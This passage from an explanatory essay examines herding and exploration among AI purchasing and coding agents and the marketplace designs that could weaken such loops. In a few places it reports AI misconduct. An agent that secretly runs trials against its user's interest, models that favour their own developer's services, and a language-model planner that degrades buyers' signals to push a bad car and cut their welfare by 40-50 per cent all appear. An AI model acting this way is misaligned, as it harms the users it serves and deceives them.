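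Whether reflection helps depends on how often the crowd is right. On MMLU, reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. It therefore helps only if, in disagreements where one side is right, the agent is right about twice as often as the crowd. That could be true when a worse product has locked in, but an agent can't tell from a download count whether this has happened. Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With their reflection step, wrong peers overturned 41.2 per cent of correct answers instead of 63.9 per cent, but right peers corrected 33.4 per cent of wrong answers instead of 52.7 per cent.

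Reasoning avoided this trade-off on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on those subjects, but changed neither significantly on subjects that depend on memory. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, but someone who knew only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

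Reasoning helped where it let the model check the answer without relying on its peers. A test suite or benchmark should be a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning being right. Hussain and Nielbo expect such tools to improve both measures but have not tested this. If they are right, running both databases on the project's own queries would protect a coding agent better than any prompt could, but an agent choosing a song or a sofa has no such test.

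One dissenting peer with the correct answer in an otherwise wrong group reduced conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA, but a dissenter with a different wrong answer had almost no effect. A "critic" agent that objects to every popular choice would therefore probably do little good unless it had evidence.

These tests used scripted peers and open models, so the numbers may differ for the strongest models. They also measured single answers, not effects on later agents. In a choice loop, an agent that resists a correct crowd harms its own user but may leave useful evidence for later agents, as the stubborn guessers in the urn experiments did.

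### Does mixing different models help?

Agents that run on different models should make less similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected for independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges would have reached about 94 per cent. The first five models supplied 90 per cent of the available independence. Better weighting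 of the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

Mixing models still helps somewhat, since 2.2 independent judges are better than one. It could also help in ways Kohli's test doesn't measure. Different models tend to choose different products, and some favour their own developer's services, so a mixed market might not converge on one seller even if its agents shared many errors.

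Agents may also treat other models' choices differently because of group labels rather than the quality of the choices. Soffer and colleagues told each model which family its seven wrong peers belonged to. Conformity was 13.3 per cent when the peers had no label, about 16 per cent when they were labelled as the model's own family, and 6.9 per cent when they were labelled as GPT models, which none of the tested models were. The models weren't conforming less to GPT peers because they had checked the answers. Conformity fell further, to 4.2 per cent, when the peers were labelled as the other group in a meaningless split between "blue" and "green".

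When one peer from the other group answered correctly, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent, averaged over the kinds of label. Most of these effects disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Removing labels that identify which model made each choice would be a precaution that needs less compute.

We don't know whether mixing models weakens a choice loop, because the song experiment never mixed them and Kohli's judges never saw each other's votes. A direct test would run the song experiment with several models in the same world.

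### Who pays for exploration?

An exploration rule exposes the agent's own user to the risk of a worse result from trying another option, a risk that the agents choosing greedily between databases avoided. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same conflict among drivers, who each want to arrive soon even though someone has to try the other routes.

In the database example, the estimated success rates are 40 per cent for A and 68 per cent for B, so each project that tries A gives up 0.28 of a success on average. If ten more trials of A would settle which is better, running them would mean about 2.8 fewer successes. There is only about a 12 per cent chance that A is better, so even knowing both rates exactly would gain each later project just 0.012 of a success on average. The trials are worthwhile only if at least 230 later projects use the results.

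An agent that ran such trials without telling a user who needs only one database would be working against that user. A builder can limit the harm by having the agent explore only when a choice is cheap and easy to reverse, or when the estimates are close. The agent will then learn least about expensive products and about newcomers that look much worse than they are.

Builders whose agents explore also help competitors whose agents don't. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proved that a chooser who watches others explore can keep its total loss constant, however long it plays, while the explorers' losses keep growing. If agents' results are public, each builder does best by leaving exploration to the others, and if they all do this, nobody explores.

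The problem is smaller when agents stay in the market and learn for themselves. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies an organiser who pays agents to try options. Agents that expect to make many choices explore partly for their own benefit, and with enough such agents, the organiser needs to pay almost nothing. Purchasing agents for large companies could do this exploring, but for one-off household purchases someone else would have to pay for it.

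## Which changes to market records and training data weaken the loop?

Ranking options by the approval rate among people who tried them, instead of by how many people chose them, has the best experimental support. Schemes that pay for exploration, or hide it among good recommendations, work in theory. Changes to training data are mostly untested. Unlike a single agent, a marketplace, a software registry or a company that trains models has access to results from all its users, so it can spread the burden of an experiment over everyone who benefits.

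### Ranking by quality

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, showed 1,621 people a list of ten science news stories. Each participant opened one story and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 16 worlds of about 100 people and used each of four kinds of list in four worlds. On some lists, a bar beside each story showed how many recommendations it had compared with the most recommended story. They measured a story's quality as its recommendations divided by its views, and updated the figure as people took part.

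| Order of the list | Popularity bars | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | no | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | no | 19% | 0.35 |

When stories were ordered by popularity, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality. When stories were ordered by quality and the bars were still shown, two stories of similar quality took all four first places, and market shares differed less from world to world (p < 0.01).

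Sorting by popularity gives one story both the best position and the longest bar. The top position drew about 30 per cent of clicks even when the order was random, so an early recommendation could move a story up the list, where it gained more readers and more recommendations. In two of the four popularity-sorted worlds, the first story that anyone recommended went on to win. Dividing recommendations by views reduces the advantage of position. If a good position doubles a story's readers, it should also roughly double its recommendations, which leaves the score about the same. The bars still drew readers towards the leading stories, but these were now mostly good ones.

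The score is fair only if position and popularity do not affect what readers think of a story once they have read it. Abeliuk and colleagues found no sign that they did, and Krumme and colleagues had found the same with songs. AI agents may differ, because a popularity count can affect how they judge an item as well as whether they look at it. A marketplace for agents would probably have to hide the counts until the agent had judged the item.

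The experiment may overstate how much more predictable the market became. The researchers pooled views and recommendations from all the worlds, so the quality order was the same everywhere at any moment. A shared order alone makes worlds more alike, even if the order is wrong, and a real marketplace has only one world to learn from. The worlds sorted by quality with bars were not significantly more unpredictable than those without bars, but Abeliuk and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 16 to 50 worlds of each kind to detect a difference of the size they saw.

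Ranking by estimated quality is also a form of greedy choice, so a story that disappoints its first few readers may not be shown to others.

### Hidden counts and shuffled positions

The random list without bars spread recommendations most evenly but discarded useful information. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) describes this trade-off, finding that seeing earlier choices raises the average share of people who choose correctly but lowers the chance that the majority is right.

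With the two databases, copying also made the typical agent more accurate but sometimes left the whole market on the worse one. The counts therefore help individual buyers but make it harder to learn which database is better. A marketplace could serve both purposes by hiding the counts while a product is new and showing them later, which is a version of Banerjee's idea.

Hiding information is difficult in practice. An agent that can't see download counts on one website can often find them on another.

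Shuffling the whole list usually puts an average product in the best position. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a milder alternative by Lerman and Hogg, who put the most recently recommended item first. This ordering lowered inequality and made the results more predictable. A marketplace could also shuffle the list for a small share of visitors to measure how much of a product's popularity comes from its position.

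### Recommending what nobody has tried

Displaying results better, or even publishing all of them, cannot provide evidence about an option that nobody picks. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how a website can get that evidence by revealing less information to its users.

In their example, each of two options has its own fixed payoff, which is the same for every customer and unknown at first. Option A's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and option B's anything from −5 to 5, so the averages are 2 and 0. Customers arrive one at a time and see only what the website shows them. The first customer picks A, which reveals A's payoff to the website.

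If the website publishes this figure, the second customer tries B only if A's payoff was below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries B. In about 21 per cent of markets, B is the better option but nobody tries it.

Suppose the website instead gives only a recommendation, and recommends B to the second customer whenever A's payoff was 1 or less. She knows this rule, so when she sees B recommended, she infers that A's payoff was between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. That is no better than B's average, so she has no reason to refuse. The website now tests B in one market out of three.

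When the website recommends B to the third customer, either the second customer tried B and found it better, or A's payoff was slightly more than 1 and nobody has tried B. She can't tell which, but the first possibility is attractive enough that she should follow the advice. Each later customer can explore a little more in the same way, so after a few customers the website has tested B regardless of A's payoff. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of customers needed doesn't grow with the size of the market, so the average loss per customer shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

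Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, extends the idea to results that vary by chance. With a small probability, the website recommends the option being tested, and otherwise it recommends the option that looks best on its evidence. Customers will follow the advice if that probability is below a third of B's expected lead, counting the lead as zero whenever the evidence favours A. For example, if the evidence puts B ahead by 0.3 in one market out of five and behind in the rest, the limit is 0.02, or one test in every 50 recommendations.

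Exploring in small doses slows learning. According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, the early schemes had larger losses than ordinary bandit algorithms by an exponentially large factor. Sellke and Slivkins later proved that once the website has a moderate number of trials of each option, it can use Thompson sampling and customers will still follow its advice.

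Waze, a navigation company, explores in a similar way. Its president admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

The method would be harder to use with software. Registries publish download counts, and anyone can read a project's bug reports, so an agent doesn't have to rely on a recommendation. The theory also assumes that customers know the website's rule and trust the website to follow it. Agents that favour products with a marketplace's badge might follow its recommendations without checking what the rule is or whether the marketplace follows it.

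### Paying for exploration

A marketplace can also pay customers to try an option that looks worse. *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier et al., 2014) studies a scheme in which the marketplace randomly selects some customers and offers them a payment large enough to make them pick what a far-sighted planner would pick. The other customers choose freely.

Let b be the total payments and ρ the total benefit from customers' choices, both as fractions of what a planner could achieve by choosing for everyone. Let γ, a number just below 1, be the weight on each customer's result relative to the previous customer's. The marketplace can guarantee ρ in every market if

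√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

When γ is close to 1, later customers count almost as much as early ones, and the best guarantee is about 1 − (1 − √b)².

| Payments, as a share of the best possible benefit | Guaranteed share of that benefit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 4% | 36% |
| 9% | 51% |
| 25% | 75% |

These figures are for the worst possible market, and a typical one would need less money.

Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, give the example of a shop that discounts cameras with few reviews. A professional photographer may refuse a worse camera at a price that tempts an amateur, and the paper's performance guarantee improves as the shop learns more about how much each customer values money. They also show that payments cannot work if the shop sees only how well a purchase turned out and not which product it was, so records need to link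 each outcome to the option that produced it.

Kremer and colleagues argue that a website that can both withhold information and pay customers should spend its whole budget on the second customer, because the others will follow its recommendations anyway.

For AI buyers, the discounts might have to be large at first, because agents in the mock shop strongly favoured products with many reviews. The discounts could shrink as reviews arrived, but a seller could relist an old product as new to get the discount again.

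### Delaying the herd

When each agent has its own evidence, a planner can keep a cascade from starting too soon. Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a planner should spend on the accuracy of agents' private signals to help them choose well. The planner should buy a perfect signal when opinion is evenly split, if its budget allows, and spend nothing when opinion is very strong.

In between, the planner should buy just enough accuracy for the agent to act on its own signal. For example, if the public belief in database A is 70 per cent, raising the accuracy of an agent's test from two thirds to 70 per cent is enough to make the agent's choice informative again. A planner that cares only about the current agent stops paying for accuracy earlier because it ignores what later agents would learn.

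In Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, agents delay herding by revealing their evidence. Each agent uses a language model to extract a few facts from a text, such as a product review, and a formula turns these into a probability that the product is bad. Until the public belief passes a threshold, each agent publishes its own observation instead of its best guess. Jain and Krishnamurthy proved that a sequence of such agents still always ends in a herd, even if each shares a limited number of private observations.

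Suppose each observation is right 70 per cent of the time, the figure used to test this rule. If rational agents saw only one another's choices, about 16 per cent of herds would be wrong. If agents published their observations until one option led by four observations, about 3 per cent would be wrong, and on average the first nine or so agents would have to publish.

The delay reduces privacy or requires more computing power or money. In a version where independent agents had to be paid, a well-chosen threshold kept at least 90 per cent of classifications correct for a moderate total payment. The planner can find a good threshold by trial and error, without knowing how accurate the agents are. Jain and Krishnamurthy also suggest using a large model for the early agents and a cheaper one later, but did not test this.

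Like the cascade model, these results assume independent evidence. If copies of one model shared a mistake, publishing their observations would only make the mistake look better supported.

### Who could misuse this control

Anyone who can steer agents towards the better option can also steer them towards a more profitable one. Arghal and colleagues simulated the sale of a car, with one language model as planner and others as buyers. When the car was bad and the planner wanted buyers to choose it anyway, the buyers' welfare fell by 40 to 50 per cent. As in the restaurant example, the planner caused this by making some signals less accurate, even though buyers knew how accurate each signal was.

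The language-model buyers were partly protected because they overreacted to signals that contradicted the prevailing view, so cascades needed a stronger public belief to start than they would among rational agents. But the planner adapted by continuing to spend when rational buyers could no longer have been persuaded.

Kremer and colleagues argue that TripAdvisor, a travel review site, has nearly the same aim as its users because its advertising income depends on the number of visitors. That argument is weaker for a marketplace that sells its own products or charges sellers for placement, and for an AI company whose coding agent can choose the company's own services.

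Selective disclosure makes misuse hard to detect because customers can't see the evidence that would show whether a recommendation for a product with a short record is a genuine test or a paid placement. A marketplace could let an auditor check how often it recommended each product and what information it had at the time. None of these papers tests such a safeguard.

### Correcting the log for exposure

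Exposure bias in a marketplace's records can mislead its next recommender, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a shop shows each visitor one product. It shows A to 90 visitors, and 27 buy it. It shows B to 10 others, and 4 buy it. A has more sales, 27 to 4, although 40% of the visitors who saw B bought it, compared with 30% for A.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each purchase by the probability that the shop showed the product.

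| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the shop shows it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Purchases | 27 | 4 |
| Weight of each purchase | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted purchases | 30 | 40 |
| Estimated purchases per visitor | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The weights correct for how often the shop shows each product. Suppose a visitor who would buy B if she saw it has a 0.1 probability of seeing it. If she sees it, her purchase counts as 10, so on average she counts as 0.1 × 10 = 1. The weighted total therefore estimates what sales of B would be if every visitor saw it.

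In this example, dividing purchases by views gives the same answer. The two methods differ when the shop shows a product mainly to people who are likely to want it. Suppose the shop has 200 visitors. Of the 100 who are fans of B, 60 per cent would buy it, and of the other 100, 20 per cent would, so the true rate is 40 per cent. The shop shows B to half the fans, 30 of whom buy it, and to a tenth of the others, 2 of whom buy it. Purchases per view come to 32 out of 60, or 53 per cent. The weighted total is 30/0.5 + 2/0.1 = 80 out of 200 visitors, or 40 per cent.

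The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. If one of B's four buyers had declined, B's rate would have been 0.30, the same as A's. The shop would need to show each product to about 180 visitors to distinguish rates of 0.30 and 0.40 with reasonable confidence.

Dividing a product's purchases by the probability that the shop shows it fails if the shop never shows it, because both numbers are zero and zero divided by zero is undefined. Extremely rare exposure is almost as bad, because one purchase of a product shown with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would count as 10,000 purchases.

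A small random slot solves this problem. Suppose the shop has 4,000 products, shows 20 on each page and fills one of the 20 places with a product chosen at random. With a million visitors a month, each product gets about 250 random views. If all the places sell equally well, the shop risks at most a twentieth of its sales. But real purchase rates are usually much lower than 30 per cent. Distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent would take about 1,200 views of each product, or nearly five months of random views.

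Filling the test slot entirely at random is simple but wasteful, because it keeps testing products that have already failed. In Slivkins's comparison, total losses grow roughly as T^(2/3) for such fixed schedules and as √T for algorithms that adapt to results, where T is the number of choices. For a million choices, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000. A shop can favour promising products in its test slot as long as every product keeps some chance of appearing and the shop records that chance.

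The correction is harder to apply when a language model writes its recommendations freely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, point out that some of the model's bias comes from its training text, and a shop's log contains no information about that bias. In their method, a model writes short descriptions of what users like. A second program estimates how well each description fits a real user and product, and how well it would fit if only the product's popularity were known. Subtracting the second estimate from the first favours descriptions that depend on the user. They report better accuracy and less popularity bias on three datasets, but did not study repeated retraining.

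### What the next model learns from

Companies that train models on public code can't use exposure probabilities, because nobody recorded which databases each developer or agent considered. A proposed alternative is to label the choices that agents made and give them less weight in training.

Suppose people wrote 4,000 projects, half of them using A, and agents wrote 6,000, 90 per cent of them using A. A's share of the training data is then 74 per cent. If each agent-written project counts for a tenth as much as a human one, the share falls to 55 per cent. But if half of the agents' projects carry no label and so count in full, it falls only to 68 per cent. Missing labels are a real problem because many coding agents leave no credit line in the code they publish.

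Down-weighting also removes examples that teach a model how to use A well, and it slows the spread of a good new tool that agents adopted first. The human projects aren't independent evidence either if developers choose tools that agents already handle well. A trainer could reduce the loss of examples by down-weighting only the lines where a project lists its libraries, but that too is untested.

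The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues' recommender, whose predictions on the film data improved only when real people supplied some of the added choices. Jain and Krishnamurthy give a theoretical reason to expect this. They describe models that train on one another's output as a sequence of agents, each learning from the one before and receiving no new evidence about the world. They leave remedies to future work.

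Adding outcome signals, such as whether the code passed its tests or the developer later replaced the library, would show a trainer which choices worked. But training only on the successes would change little. Suppose 900 projects use A and 70 per cent of them succeed, while 100 use B and 90 per cent succeed. That leaves 630 successful projects with A and 90 with B, so A's share drops only from 90 to 87.5 per cent. The trainer would have to compare success rates, as Abeliuk and colleagues did in an experiment that ranked stories for people. Using that comparison to train a model that picks software is still a proposal, and an agent's success rate with a tool also depends on how much it practised with that tool in training.

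Supplying agents with current documentation while they work could reduce that advantage without any retraining. An agent that can read the manual of a two-year-old library needs fewer examples of it in its training data. To affect the choice, the documentation has to arrive before the agent picks a tool. Listing alternatives may not be enough, since Catal and colleagues found that this did not reliably reduce models' preference for their own company's services. Sellers also write most documentation, and praise influences agents. A registry could limit this influence by publishing a short factual summary of every library in the same format. Anyone could test the effect of such summaries by rerunning Amplifying's requests with and without them and comparing the picks.
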